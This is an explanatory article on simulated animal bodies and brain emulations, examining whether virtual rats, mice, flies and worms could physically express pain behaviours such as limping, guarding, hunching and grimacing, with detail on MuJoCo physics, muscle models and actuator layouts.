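# Virtual animal bodies and the pain behaviours they can express

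## Pain behaviours, brain emulations and the bodies they are given

A virtual animal body, or body model, is a simulated animal inside a physics engine, software that computes how objects move when forces act on them. It has segments, joints, mass, sensors and actuators, which turn commands into force or torque. Neuroscientists and engineers have built such bodies for the rat, the mouse, the fruit fly and *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. Some groups now drive these bodies with simulated nervous systems. The most ambitious of these systems are brain emulations, which aim to copy a particular nervous system's neurons, connections and activity closely enough to reproduce what it does.

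Nobody knows whether an emulated animal could suffer. If one could, observers would probably begin with the signs they already use for live animals, because a live rat cannot describe its pain either. A pain behaviour is an observable movement or posture that people treat as evidence of pain. Familiar examples in mammals are guarding an injured limb, limping, writhing, hunching the back and grimacing. Each requires body parts that can move in the right way. The pain behaviours an emulated animal could show therefore depend on its brain, its body and the link between them.

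### Where brain emulation stands

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish emulation from simulation, following Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. They define a simulation as matching a system's outputs by any means that works, and an emulation as matching them by implementing the same internal causes at a chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will probably invent one, whereas an emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing. Similarly, a program trained on recordings of lame rats could produce a convincing limp with nothing inside it that corresponds to a sore paw.

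Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 percent of the animal's neurons. To call it an emulation, they also require verified wiring, many cell types, connections that change with experience, and neuromodulators (chemicals that shift the state of whole circuits). No existing model scores well on all their criteria, so the word "emulation" still mostly describes a goal.

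The worm has about 300 neurons, and biologists have had a map of them and their synapses, called a connectome, since 1986. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, connected a simulation of those neurons to a simulated body, but information ran only from neurons to muscles. In 2024, BAAIWorm added feedback from the body to the neurons. Its simulated body has 96 muscles, its sensory input changes as it moves, and it zigzags towards a simulated chemical. However, it models only 136 of the worm's neurons, and finding the chemical is the only behaviour it reproduces.

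In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the fruit fly brain that includes more than 127,400 of its roughly 140,000 neurons, just over the 90 percent threshold. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, leaks charge, and fires when it crosses a threshold. The modellers took the wiring from the connectome and fitted one free parameter, the overall strength of a synapse. The model agreed with experiment on 91 percent of 164 predictions, and its main tests concerned feeding and antennal grooming. However, the model neurons are silent until something stimulates them, and neuromodulators act only as simple excitation. The model also leaves out the ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord, which contains the leg motor neurons. It therefore covers only about three quarters of the roughly 166,000 neurons in the whole central nervous system. Shiu's group did not give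 the model a body. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the company Eon Systems showed a 139,255-neuron fly brain walking and grooming in a body in March 2026, but without any capacity for memory.

Emulating a mouse brain is much further off. The brain has about 70 million neurons, and the largest piece densely reconstructed so far is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain's volume. Modellers have simulated a column of mouse visual cortex with some 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. The Blue Brain Project simulated 4.2 million neurons of rat somatosensory cortex, but had to infer the connections largely from where the branches of neighbouring cells come close to each other. Neither model has a spinal cord, so neither has a natural route for receiving signals from an injured paw or sending a command to lift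 it.

Schons, who led the 2025 survey, wrote in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* in October 2025 that no brain-controlled biomechanical rodent yet existed. A controller moves the virtual rats and mice, using a program or network to turn a goal or neural activity into actuator commands. Engineers train this controller instead of copying it from a rodent. Schons calls the whole collection of digital animals "the world's most disappointing zoo" and judges that anyone can still tell them from real ones. In May 2026, however, the Allen Institute in Seattle reported scientists' estimate that full emulations of the fly and zebrafish brains could arrive in three to eight years.

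### Why an emulated brain gets a body

A brain model that produces only patterns of firing is hard to judge, but attaching it to a body turns the firing into behaviour, which people can compare with the real animal's. Anthony Zador and colleagues have proposed an "embodied Turing test" on this basis, which a virtual animal passes when its behaviour is indistinguishable from the real animal's. Taken literally, the test would cover injured animals as well as healthy ones. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate it with a beaver building a dam and a fly taking evasive action.

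Another reason is that a living brain works in a loop with its body. Each step changes the sensations from the legs, which in turn change the next step. Zanichelli and colleagues note that people who think embodiment is necessary often point to the deficits that follow when a living brain loses sensation or movement.

Views differ on how closely an emulation's body must match the original animal's. Some argue that learned skills fit particular limb lengths, masses and muscles, and that the body's hormones influence temperament and drives, so a generic body would lose part of the animal. Others reply that people who lose limbs or live with artificial cochleas remain who they were. On that view, a body is adequate if it lets the brain act on its environment and sense the results. This looser standard carries a risk for pain behaviour that has little to do with identity, because a body good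 enough for walking may be unable to make the movements an animal makes only when it is hurt.

### Nociception, pain and the signs people look for

Nociception is the detection and processing of harmful stimuli. In a mammal it begins in nociceptors, sensory neurons that respond to heat, pressure or chemicals capable of damaging tissue, and the signals travel to the spinal cord and brain. The International Association for the Study of Pain describes pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" associated with actual or potential tissue damage. Nociception can occur without pain, which is why the physiologist Charles Sherrington coined a separate word for it in the early 1900s.

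In *Methods Used to Evaluate Pain Behaviors in Rodents*, Deuis, Dvorakova and Vetter (2017) argue that no test measures pain in an animal directly. Researchers infer it from "pain-like" behaviour, and any single reaction might have another cause. They also hold that people must assume an animal can feel pain from a procedure that would hurt a human, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The two positions are compatible because the second is a rule for treating animals decently under uncertainty, and it doesn't imply that a flick of the paw measures what the animal feels.

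Many rodent tests rely on evoked reflexes. An experimenter presses a calibrated nylon filament against the sole of a hind paw and notes whether the animal pulls away, or shines heat on its tail and times the flick. These brief responses may not require any experience. Deuis and colleagues mention that the tail flick occurs even in lightly anaesthetised animals. Other evoked responses involve more of the nervous system. A mouse on a hot plate licks its paw or jumps, which Yam, Loh and colleagues (2020), in *Overview of Neurological Mechanism of Pain Profile*, attribute to processing above the spinal cord.

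Spontaneous pain behaviours appear without prompting by an experimenter, and sustained ones long outlast the injury that caused them. Yam and colleagues describe how a rat or mouse responds to an injection of dilute formalin into the paw. The animal reacts within five minutes, goes relatively quiet for about ten, and from around the fifteenth minute begins a second bout that lasts 40 to 60 minutes. Researchers have become more interested in measuring such behaviours because results from reflex tests have often failed to carry over to human patients. The distinction between evoked and spontaneous behaviours is not sharp, though. A rat puts pressure on its sore paw when it walks, so Deuis and colleagues allow that changes in weight bearing and gait may be partly evoked.

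How long a pain behaviour lasts could matter a great deal for an emulation. A withdrawal reflex needs only a short path from sensor to muscle, but an emulated animal can favour one leg for an hour only if something in the model stays changed for that long. An emulated fly brain with fixed synapses, neurons that are silent at rest and almost no neuromodulation has few ways to maintain such a change, unless a simulated wound keeps the sensors firing the whole time.

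Two of the five classic signs concern the limbs. Guarding means holding, shielding or keeping weight off an injured body part. Pain researchers score it in rats and mice, mostly at the hind paw, and veterinarians look for it in dogs, cats and other animals. Limping is an uneven gait in which the animal puts less weight on one leg than on the opposite leg, or spends less time on it. Researchers measure it in rodents with glass walkways and cameras that record each paw print, while veterinarians grade it by eye in dogs, horses and cattle.

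Writhing and hunching involve the trunk. A writhing animal repeatedly contracts its abdomen and stretches its body and hindlimbs. Drug researchers count these contractions as an early screen for painkillers, usually in mice injected in the abdomen with dilute acetic acid. A hunched animal stands or sits with its back arched upwards, its head low and its feet drawn in beneath it. Laboratory veterinarians and animal-care staff watch for this posture in mice and rats, but it can be a sign of general illness as readily as of pain.

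A grimace is a set of facial changes that accompanies pain, such as narrowed eyes and pulled-back ears. Researchers and animal-care staff rate it with a grimace scale, a fixed list of these changes, which are called "action units". Grimace scales exist for mice, rats, pigs, sheep and horses.

All of these definitions come from work on mammals. A fly could favour a leg but has no mammalian face, and a worm has neither limbs nor a face, so some of the listed behaviours do not apply to them.

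### Three questions to keep apart

Researchers built the existing body models to study movement, not to detect distress. They used the fly bodies to study walking, grooming and flight, and the BAAIWorm body to study crawling towards a chemical. Many such models now run on fast physics engines developed largely in robotics and reinforcement learning, where the priorities were speed and reliable contact between surfaces. If a body cannot arch its back or close its eyes, this is most likely because nobody needed it to make those movements.

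That history makes it risky to ask only whether an emulated animal "could show pain". That phrase combines three questions that need different kinds of evidence.

1. Can the body make the movement? A body can express a behaviour if some sequence of actuator commands makes it produce the movement in a form an observer would recognise. This is a matter of joints, muscles and surfaces, and an engineer could settle it with no brain attached.
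2. Does the link between brain and body carry the command? Something has to translate the firing of emulated neurons into actuator commands, and a translator that researchers trained only on walking may have no output for anything else.
3. Would the movement be evidence of pain? An animator could make the same body limp by hand, so the answer turns on what produced the movement.

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington describe a deliberately absurd chimera, which they made by connecting the worm's connectome to a model of a fly's body. Sensory signals from the fly body went into the worm's network, and an artificial neural network learned, by trial and reward, to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. The chimera walked much like a fly. The group calls the result biologically meaningless and presents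 it as a warning that realistic behaviour does not prove that the nervous system is realistic. The body could make the movement and the link did carry commands, but the chimera's gait revealed nothing about worms or flies, and a limp would have revealed nothing more.

Public discussion has already confused the question of whether a simulated brain controls its virtual body with the question of whether it feels anything. In September 2026, after the release of a connectome of the male fly's central nervous system (the subject of Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*), people posted videos of fly brains apparently playing video games, and at least one onlooker worried that hobbyists were torturing a virtual fly. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replied that nobody had uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Mineault added that most of the demonstrations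 with traceable source code lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The missing loop is a good reason to distrust the videos, but it does not by itself rule out feeling, since a surgical patient who wakes under a paralysing drug can be in severe pain without moving.

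## Joints, torques, muscles and contact in a simulated body

A virtual rat's ability to limp or arch its back depends on a calculation that the physics engine repeats hundreds of times per simulated second. MuJoCo, an engine popular in robotics and neuroscience, is a good example because its documentation describes the calculation in full and most of the method is standard.

### One step, from command to sensor

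Suppose a virtual rat is standing on a floor and its controller commands it to lift its left hind paw. The physics engine advances time in short steps. *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (Wei, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) simulates a human body in steps of 2 milliseconds and updates the command every 20 milliseconds, so each command lasts ten steps.

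According to MuJoCo's *Computation*, a step starts with geometry. From the joint angles, the engine works out where every segment is, which surfaces touch, and how much leverage each actuator has in that posture. It adds up the passive forces, such as springs in the joints, and then reads the command. The actuator turns the command into a force, and the leverage turns the force into a torque at one or more joints. The engine can now work out how the body accelerates:

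*M v̇ + c = τ + Jᵀf*

Here *v̇* is the acceleration of every degree of freedom, *M* describes how the body's mass resists it, and *c* covers gravity and the forces that come with rotation. On the right, *τ* is the torque from actuators, springs and outside pushes. *f* holds the forces from contacts and joint limits, which *Jᵀ* converts into torques at the joints. The engine has to solve for *f* because the floor pushes back only as hard as the feet press on it. It then updates the speeds and angles for the next step.

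As the rat's paw leaves the floor, the force under it falls to zero. The other three feet then carry the animal's whole weight, so the total force under them rises. Nobody has to program this shift of weight, and a researcher could measure it from the contact forces, much as a pain laboratory measures it in a live rat.

A sensor in a simulated body is a number that the engine copies out of its calculation, such as a joint angle or the force under a foot. The modelling guide for MuJoCo notes that sensors do not affect the simulation. A virtual paw can therefore take a crushing force without its tissue tearing or swelling, and the leg works as well as before. An injury exists only if the modeller adds one, by altering the body or by sending the controller a signal. The timing of a flinch also depends on what the modeller adds. Wei and colleagues give their controller instantaneous, noise-free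 readings, whereas a real nerve takes time to carry a signal.

### Segments, limits and skin

Most virtual bodies with limbs consist of rigid segments linked by joints. In *A Whole-Body Musculoskeletal Model of the Mouse* (Ramalingasetty, Danner and colleagues, 2021), each segment represents a bone and the flesh around it, with a mass estimated from its volume. A rigid segment cannot bend, swell or tighten, so how modellers divide a body limits what it can do. One version of the human body in *KINESIS* (2025) has 80 muscles in the legs and a single rigid volume for everything above them. Its back puts weight on the legs but can't arch. Another version, with 290 muscles, has a lower back that can move.

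Each joint has a range of motion, and models differ in how they enforce it. MuJoCo treats the end of the range like a contact and applies a force that pushes the joint back. Ramalingasetty and colleagues instead used a spring and damper that start to resist once the joint passes its limit, to imitate a stretched ligament.

Many joints also have passive stiffness inside their range. A spring pulls the joint towards a resting angle with a torque of −*kθ*, where *θ* is the joint's angle from rest and *k* is the stiffness. OpenSim, a program widely used in biomechanics, includes passive springs and dampers for structures such as ligaments. Passive stiffness matters most for postures that an animal holds. If the spine is flat at rest, the body stays hunched only while an actuator works against the springs. A modeller could also give the spine a curved resting shape, and the body would then hunch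 with its actuators off. That hunch would not count as a pain behaviour, because no command produced it.

The surface shown on screen often differs from the one used in the physics. The engine detects contact using collision shapes, which are usually simple solids such as capsules or ellipsoids. A skin is a visible surface stretched over the body's segments. MuJoCo's *XML Reference* states that skins are only for display and that collisions involve the shapes underneath. When a furry virtual rat presses a paw to its belly, the paw may therefore be touching a capsule, and any dent in the fur is only visual.

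An accurate mesh of a bone or body part can also mislead. MuJoCo can import such a mesh, but for collisions it replaces the mesh with its convex hull, the smallest shape without hollows that encloses it. A paw touching a sunken flank made from one mesh would therefore make contact as if the hollow were filled in. The engine does support deformable objects that collide, and some worm simulators use particle-based soft bodies, so the limitation comes from how people usually build limbed animals.

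### Turning the joint or pulling on the bone

In a torque-driven body, the actuator turns the joint directly. The controller commands either a torque or a target angle. With a target angle, the actuator acts like a motorised spring, pushing harder the further the joint is from the target. The modeller normally sets the spring's stiffness in advance, so the controller can change the posture from moment to moment but can't easily stiffen the joint while holding the same posture.

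A muscle-driven body has simulated muscles that pull on its bones. Most use a Hill-type muscle, in which the tension *T* is

*T = T*ₘₐₓ · [*a · f*L(*l*) · *f*V(*v*) + *f*P(*l*)]

*T*ₘₐₓ is the greatest active force the muscle can produce at a constant length. The activation *a* runs from 0 to 1. The factor *f*L makes active force depend on fibre length *l*, with a peak at one best length. The factor *f*V makes it depend on speed *v*, so that a muscle is weaker while shortening and stronger while being stretched. The last term, *f*P, is the elastic pull of a stretched muscle, which is present even at zero activation. Full Hill-type models also include a springy tendon in series with the muscle, but the tendon is treated as rigid in both MuJoCo and the mouse model.

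Muscle activation lags behind the command. The usual time constants are 10 milliseconds for switching on and 40 milliseconds for switching off, and both vary with the current activation. A muscle close to full activation begins to relax with an effective time constant of 20 milliseconds, which grows to 80 milliseconds as activation approaches zero.

The torque also depends on the route the muscle takes past the joint. Its moment arm is the change in muscle length for a small change in joint angle:

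*r = ∂l/∂θ*

In this formula, *l* is the length of muscle and tendon together. The sign needs some care. If the muscle gets shorter as *θ* increases, *r* is negative. MuJoCo counts a pulling force as negative as well, so the force is *F* = −*T*. The torque at joint *j* is then the sum over all muscles *i*:

*τⱼ = Σᵢ rᵢⱼ Fᵢ*

The two negatives give a positive torque, so the muscle turns the joint in the direction that shortens the muscle. Modellers who count tension as positive put a minus sign in front of the sum instead. A muscle that shortens by 1 millimetre per radian and pulls with 0.5 newtons produces 0.5 newton-millimetres of torque. Muscles can only pull, so a joint that has to move both ways needs at least two muscles, or one muscle and a spring.

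### What muscles add for pain behaviour

An animal can stiffen a joint by co-contraction, tensing the muscles on both sides at once. When two matched muscles on opposite sides of a joint, each with a moment arm of size *ρ*, pull with equal tension, their torques cancel and the joint stays where it is. If something then pushes the joint through a small angle *δ*, one muscle stretches by *ρδ* and pulls harder, while the other shortens by the same amount and pulls less. If active tension rises with length at a rate *s* at full activation, the pair resists with a torque of 2*asρ²δ* at activation *a*. Doubling the activation of both muscles doubles this resistance without changing the posture. This holds only while the muscles are shorter than the length at which active tension peaks. Beyond that length, active tension falls as a muscle stretches, and the effect reverses.

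Stiffness of this kind can arise for reasons unrelated to injury, though it might look like protective tensing around one. Wei and colleagues report that ordinary trial-and-error learning often drives bodies with many muscles into rigid co-contraction. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Embodied AI with MuscleMimic*, found that shortening the activation time constant to 1 millisecond was enough to make their simulated human move more stiffly. An observer who sees a stiff virtual animal should check the learning method and the activation time constant before considering pain as an explanation.

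Tremor needs commands that alternate quickly. A torque-driven joint can follow such commands directly, but a muscle smooths them because it relaxes more slowly than it tenses, and fast enough alternation produces a steady partial contraction. The controller's update rate also limits tremor frequency. With a new command every 20 milliseconds, a full cycle of pulling and releasing takes at least 40 milliseconds, so the commands can't produce a tremor faster than 25 cycles per second. In living animals, delays in the reflex loop between muscle and spinal cord contribute to tremor, but Wei and colleagues' simulation has no such delays.

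Most of these muscles never tire. Given the same command, length and speed, they pull as hard after an hour as in the first second. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their Hill-type muscles do not fully capture fatigue or the way a muscle's force depends on its recent history. Real animals shift position or put the foot down when a held posture becomes tiring. A virtual rat that holds one paw still for an hour may do so only because its muscles do not tire.

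Weakness is much easier to add, since a modeller can lower *T*ₘₐₓ for a single muscle. Li and colleagues multiplied every muscle's maximum force by five to get their simulated human to jump, partly because the model's tendons don't stretch and so can't store energy for the take-off. Weakening a muscle is closer to what happens in an animal than lowering the torque limit at one joint of a torque-driven body, because it affects every joint the muscle crosses, by amounts that change with posture. Either kind of weakness can cause a limp without any signal that resembles pain.

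Muscle activity can also differ in ways an observer can't see in the movement. Wei and colleagues trained separate controllers to reproduce the same human walk. One group only had to match the movement, and its muscle activity correlated at 0.48 on average with recordings from a real walker's muscles. Another group was also rewarded for matching those recordings and reached 0.97. The joint movements were nearly identical in both groups, and the forces under the feet were about equally close to the measured ones. A leg can take the same step whether it is tense or relaxed, so some protective tensing would appear only in the muscle data.

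### One tendon, several joints

Animals have many small joints in the spine and tail, so modellers often drive several with one actuator to save effort. MuJoCo offers a "fixed tendon" for this, an abstract cord whose length is a weighted sum of joint angles.

Suppose a virtual back has three joints with angles *θ₁*, *θ₂* and *θ₃*, from front to rear, where a positive angle arches the back upwards. One tendon connects them:

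*L = c₁θ₁ + c₂θ₂ + c₃θ₃*

The moment arm at each joint is its weight *c*, so a single actuator force *F* produces torques of *c₁F*, *c₂F* and *c₃F*. Each joint has a spring with stiffness *k*. If we leave out gravity and contact, each joint settles where its spring balances the tendon:

*θᵢ = (cᵢ/kᵢ) F*

If the three weights are equal and the spring stiffnesses are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, a command that bends the front joint by 20° bends the middle joint by 10° and the rear joint by 5°. Halving the force gives 10°, 5° and 2.5°. Reversing the original force gives −20°, −10° and −5°, which is a sagging back. Because the command changes all three angles together, it can only move the spine through postures that lie on a single line. With nonlinear springs, they would lie on a single curve.

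This back can't arch by 20° at the front and stay flat at the rear, since no value of *F* gives *θ₁* = 20° and *θ₃* = 0°. Gravity or a wall might push it into that shape, but the controller couldn't produce it. A second tendon with different weights would expand the available postures from a line to a surface, and a third could let the controller set each joint separately within its limits. A single muscle in place of the two-way actuator would cover only half of that line.

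The effect of joint coupling on pain behaviour depends on the posture an observer is looking for. One command may be enough to produce an even arch, but a hunch confined to the lower back may be impossible or may come with an unwanted bend in the neck. Some coupling reproduces real anatomy rather than serving as a shortcut. Li and colleagues built a full human body with 123 joints and added 51 coupling constraints to match joints that really do move together, leaving 72 independent degrees of freedom by their count.

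### A checklist for a body

For a body to be able to express a behaviour, it has to meet six conditions.

1. The moving part exists. A body without eyelids cannot narrow its eyes.
2. The part has a degree of freedom in the right direction. The back of the legs-only human in *KINESIS* fails here, because it belongs to one rigid block.
3. An actuator drives that degree of freedom, with enough independence from its neighbours. The mouse that Ramalingasetty and colleagues built has joints along the spine but muscles only in its limbs. Its back can bend when something pushes it, and no muscle of its own can arch it.
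4. The joint has enough range, and the actuator has enough force to reach the posture and hold it for as long as the behaviour lasts.
5. The contact physics supports the movement. Limping needs friction and realistic forces under each foot. Shielding a wound with a paw needs collision shapes on both the paw and the wounded part, and the engine must let them touch.
6. An observer can see the result, either on the rendered body or in measurements such as the force under each foot.

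An engineer can usually check the first three conditions by reading the model file carefully. To check the fourth, the engineer can fit a recording of a hunched rat to the model's skeleton, have the engine solve the equation of motion for the torques that the posture would require, and compare them with what the actuators can supply. Checking the fifth and sixth requires running the simulation with scripted commands.

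It is important to check which joints and muscles are active when a simulated body is run, because some may be disabled. Zuo, He and colleagues (2023) introduced a human body with 90 segments, 206 joints and 700 muscle units in *Self Model for Embodied Intelligence*, but locked most of the torso joints in their walking experiments to make it easier to control. Li and colleagues let users switch off the finger muscles, which cuts the independent degrees of freedom from 72 to 32.

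A failed attempt to train a behaviour is weak evidence that the body can't produce it. Zuo and colleagues wrote that their 700-muscle human model frequently collapsed with earlier learning methods. In 2026, Wei and colleagues got a version of the same body to do cartwheels and backflips, mostly because of better training and faster simulation. Success is much stronger evidence, since one scripted sequence that produces a recognisable limp shows that the body can limp.

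### Human bodies with hundreds of muscles

The two large human models of 2026 are both driven by simulated muscles. MuscleMimic, from Li and colleagues, has 416 muscles. A single controller learned from 972 recorded movements, mainly walking, turning and running, and then completed about 93 percent of its attempts at movements it had not trained on. MS-Emulator, from Wei and colleagues, has about 700 muscles. It tracks the joint angles of a human walk to within about 2° on average and those of acrobatic movements to within about 7°. A trained network sends the commands to its muscles, and the model contains no emulated brain, despite its name.

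MuscleMimic and MS-Emulator differ in which parts of the body can make contact. MuscleMimic covers the whole body with capsules and ellipsoids that can collide with each other and with the floor, so its human could in principle hold one arm against its side. Wei and colleagues describe contact shapes only for the feet and hands of MS-Emulator. Those are enough for a cartwheel, but if the figure curled up on its side, nothing would stop its ribs from passing through the floor.

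Li and colleagues fit recorded human movements to their skeleton using a statistical body shape derived from healthy people of average proportions. They warn that this fitting could smooth over or entirely lose clinically important features of asymmetric gaits. The legs have the joints and muscles needed to limp, but a controller trained on such data might never receive a good example of a limp.

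Neither model appears to have facial muscles. MuscleMimic combines existing models of the arms, legs and back. Its head and neck are a single segment with 2.8 percent of body mass, compared with about 8 percent in a real person. Zuo and colleagues describe the muscles in MS-Emulator's body model as moving the torso and limbs. The figure of 700 exceeds the roughly 640 skeletal muscles in a person because the modellers split wide muscles into several units, so it doesn't mean that the model includes every muscle. Adding more muscles of the same type wouldn't produce a grimace, because they pull on rigid bones, whereas many human facial muscles pull on skin, which MuJoCo only displays.

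## What the virtual rat and mouse can and cannot move

The best-developed rodent bodies are a rat with actuators from its jaw to its tail but no muscles, and a mouse with muscles only in its legs. Neither can narrow its eyes, pull back its ears or tense its belly.

### The virtual rodent, part by part

Recent virtual rats share one body, the virtual rodent. In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (2019), Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues built it in MuJoCo from measurements of Long-Evans rats, a common laboratory strain. They dissected two rats to weigh the limbs, head, tail and organs, and measured body segment lengths on several more. The intestines, stomach and liver made up about a sixth of the rats' mass, but in a body made of rigid segments they contribute only weight.

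*A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* (Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues, 2024) gives the virtual rat's body 74 degrees of freedom, 38 of them controllable. *MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides the 74 into three numbers for the body's position, four for its orientation and 67 for its joint angles. The four orientation numbers describe only three independent rotations, so a strict count would be 73. No actuator sets position or orientation directly, so the virtual rat has to push against the floor to change them, as a live rat does.

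That leaves 38 actuators for 67 joint angles. TensorFlow's *rlu locomotion*, a dataset whose layout matches this body, has 38 actions, 30 joint readings and 8 tendon readings. So 30 actuators turn one joint each, and the other eight each pull a tendon. These tendons control the remaining 37 joint angles, which are in the neck, back and tail. Each tendon bends a row of joints together, as in the three-jointed back described earlier.

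A full list of actuators is available for Rat v2, a revised version of the body that Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* in November 2026. From front to back, the actuators are:

- **Head:** one opens and closes the jaw, and one tips the head up and down on the neck.
- **Neck:** three tendons bend it up and down, bend it sideways and twist it.
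- **Each foreleg:** three actuators move the shoulder blade and two the shoulder, with one each for the elbow, wrist and fingers.
- **Lower back:** three tendons arch or flatten it, bend it sideways and twist it.
- **Each hind leg:** three actuators move the hip, with one each for the knee, ankle and toes.
- **Tail:** two tendons bend it up and down and sideways.

Bhattasali and colleagues list their changes to the 2019 body, and none adds or removes a part that an actuator moves. Both versions have actuators for 30 joints and 8 tendons, so the original virtual rodent almost certainly moves the same parts.

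The jaw is the only part of Rat v2's face that moves. The model has no actuators for the ears, eyelids, whiskers, tongue, abdominal wall or the part of the spine that carries the ribs. Merel and colleagues measured their rats' ears, which averaged 18.5 millimetres, and eyes, which averaged 8.2 millimetres, but did not make either movable in the model. They acknowledge that the virtual rodent has far fewer actuators and touch sensors than a real one, and no sensation from its whiskers.

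The fur adds no movement to make up for the missing parts. Merel and colleagues call the skin "purely cosmetic". Rat v2 comes with three coats (gray, black-hooded and cinnamon). Its designers tied each point of the skin to the segments beneath it, so the fur moves only when a segment does. To make this rat blink, a modeller would have to add an eyelid as a new segment, with a joint and an actuator.

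Touch sensation is similarly sparse. The original body has one touch sensor in each paw, which registers only whether there is contact. Rat v2 has two force sensors in each paw, one at the digits and one at the palm or heel, so a controller can detect when one foot is carrying less weight than another. Pressure on the belly or flank produces no touch signal unless a modeller adds a sensor there.

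### Joints that turn without muscles

The virtual rodent has 38 actuators, none of which is a muscle. Aldarondo and colleagues' controller, which learned by imitating recorded rats, sends torque commands 50 times per second. The human body MS-Emulator uses the same rate, so the same limit on tremor applies.

Accounts of the original actuators differ. Bhattasali and colleagues write that the 2019 body used position actuators, which take a target angle, and that they replaced these with torque actuators. Aldarondo and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both describe torque commands on the same skeleton. The accounts probably differ because research groups swap the actuators to suit their experiments. Zhang and colleagues swapped them in one test and found that a controller learning from scratch could climb out of a bowl-shaped pit with position actuators but not with torque actuators. The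 body counts as torque-driven in both cases.

The virtual rat has no muscles, so it can't tense both sides of a joint at once. A controller could imitate stiffness by opposing every disturbance with a torque, but it could react only at its next command, up to 20 milliseconds later. Observers also can't check muscle activity for protective tensing.

Bhattasali and colleagues added a partial substitute. In what they call flexor-extensor control, two adjustable springs pull each joint in opposite directions, and the torque is

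*τ = a*ₑ*k*ₑ(*q*ₑ − *q*) + *a*𝒻*k*𝒻(*q*𝒻 − *q*)

Here *q* is the joint's current angle. The extensor spring pulls it towards *q*ₑ with stiffness *k*ₑ and activation *a*ₑ, and the flexor spring pulls it towards *q*𝒻 in the same way. Suppose both stiffnesses equal *k* and the springs pull towards +40° and −40°. With both activations at 0.4, the joint rests at 0° with a total stiffness of 0.8*k*. Raising both to 0.8 leaves it at 0° but doubles the stiffness. With activations of 0.6 and 0.2, the joint settles at 20° and the stiffness is again 0.8*k*. A Rat v2 joint under this kind of control can therefore brace without moving.

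These springs are still much simpler than Hill-type muscles. Each pair acts on a single degree of freedom, whereas many real muscles cross two joints. The springs' force doesn't depend on how fast the joint is moving, and they respond to commands without delay. Bhattasali and colleagues suggest adding velocity dependence and a response delay in future.

The type of actuation changed how the virtual rat walked. Bhattasali and colleagues trained the same controller, a network modelled on spinal cord circuits, with four types of actuation. Flexor-extensor control earned the highest reward and direct torque the lowest. Under position control, the paws moved in sharp arcs and touched the ground only briefly, while under flexor-extensor control they stayed on the ground longer. Pain researchers measure how long paws stay on the ground, so a comparison between two virtual rats would need the same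 type of actuator in both.

### The same rat in different simulations

Merel and colleagues' virtual rodent reared, jumped, ran, climbed and spun while performing tasks, and Aldarondo and colleagues' version also imitated grooming and scratching. When Zhang and colleagues fitted the virtual rodent's skeleton to 23 tracked points on live rats, the median error was about 5 millimetres, less than 5 percent of an adult's body length. Some of that error comes from tracking the live animal. The fit is good enough to show rearing or crouching, but it could easily miss a change in posture of two or three millimetres.

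A simulation may use only part of what the virtual body can do. To save computing time, Zhang and colleagues calculated contact forces only between the extremities and the ground, and they acknowledge that this affects grooming and other behaviour in which the animal touches itself. Their rat can move a forepaw to its face, but the paw can't press on it. Bhattasali and colleagues' controller uses 31 of the 38 actuators, those of the limbs and lower back, and holds the remaining joints near their resting positions. That rat walks with its mouth closed and its neck and tail nearly rigid, so a viewer might wrongly conclude that the body can't move them.

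The version of the body also matters. Bhattasali and colleagues reshaped the limbs so that all four paws rest on the ground in the default pose, which suggests that not all of them did in the 2019 version. A difference in the weight on each foot could therefore come from the body version rather than an injury. They also widened the range of the toe and finger joints so that the digits can flex, and cut the number of tail segments from 28 to 6 to reduce computation. The trained rat still flexes its knees and elbows less than a live rat does when the leg swings forward. Bhattasali and colleagues think that either the controller or the body could be responsible.

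### A mouse with muscles only in its legs

The whole-body mouse that Ramalingasetty and colleagues published in 2021 has almost the opposite strengths. It weighs 34 grams, measures 17 centimetres from head to tail tip, and has 108 bones and 225 rotational joints. Each vertebra can bend up, down and sideways relative to its neighbour, but can't twist. No tendon ties the vertebrae together, so the spine could take far more shapes than the rat's. However, the head is a single bone with no separate jaw.

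The mouse has no muscles to move most of these joints. All 59 of its distinct muscles are in the limbs, so its head, neck, back and tail are passive.

The hind legs are the part of the model best supported by evidence. Ramalingasetty and colleagues took the muscle attachment points from an earlier model of a single mouse hindlimb by Charles and colleagues and transferred them to the bones of their own model. To check this, they compared the moment arms of six muscles at the hip, knee and ankle, and the two models agreed well throughout the range of motion.

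The forelegs were harder to build. Ramalingasetty and colleagues located the attachment points of 17 forelimb muscles using an atlas of a 14.5-day-old mouse embryo, and took fibre lengths and muscle sizes from a separate study. They knew of no published measurements, in mice or rats, for the forelimb muscles that attach to the shoulder blade or spine, so they left out the muscles that run from the trunk to the shoulder. In a live mouse, those muscles do much of the swinging and steadying of the foreleg.

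The shoulder that remains has too few muscles. Only the long head of the biceps pulls the foreleg backwards. Two muscles draw the leg in towards the body in some postures, but each moves it outwards in others because its moment arm changes sign as the joint turns. A controller might have difficulty holding the foreleg against the chest, even though the joint allows that position.

Muscle strength is also uncertain. Ramalingasetty and colleagues varied the muscle settings by up to 10 percent and recorded the effect on the torque at each joint. Ankle torque depended most on tendon slack length, the length a tendon must exceed before it transmits force. The researchers know of no practical way to measure this length in a mouse, so they estimated it by numerical optimisation. If the simulated mouse had a weak ankle, a poor estimate would be a more obvious explanation than an injury.

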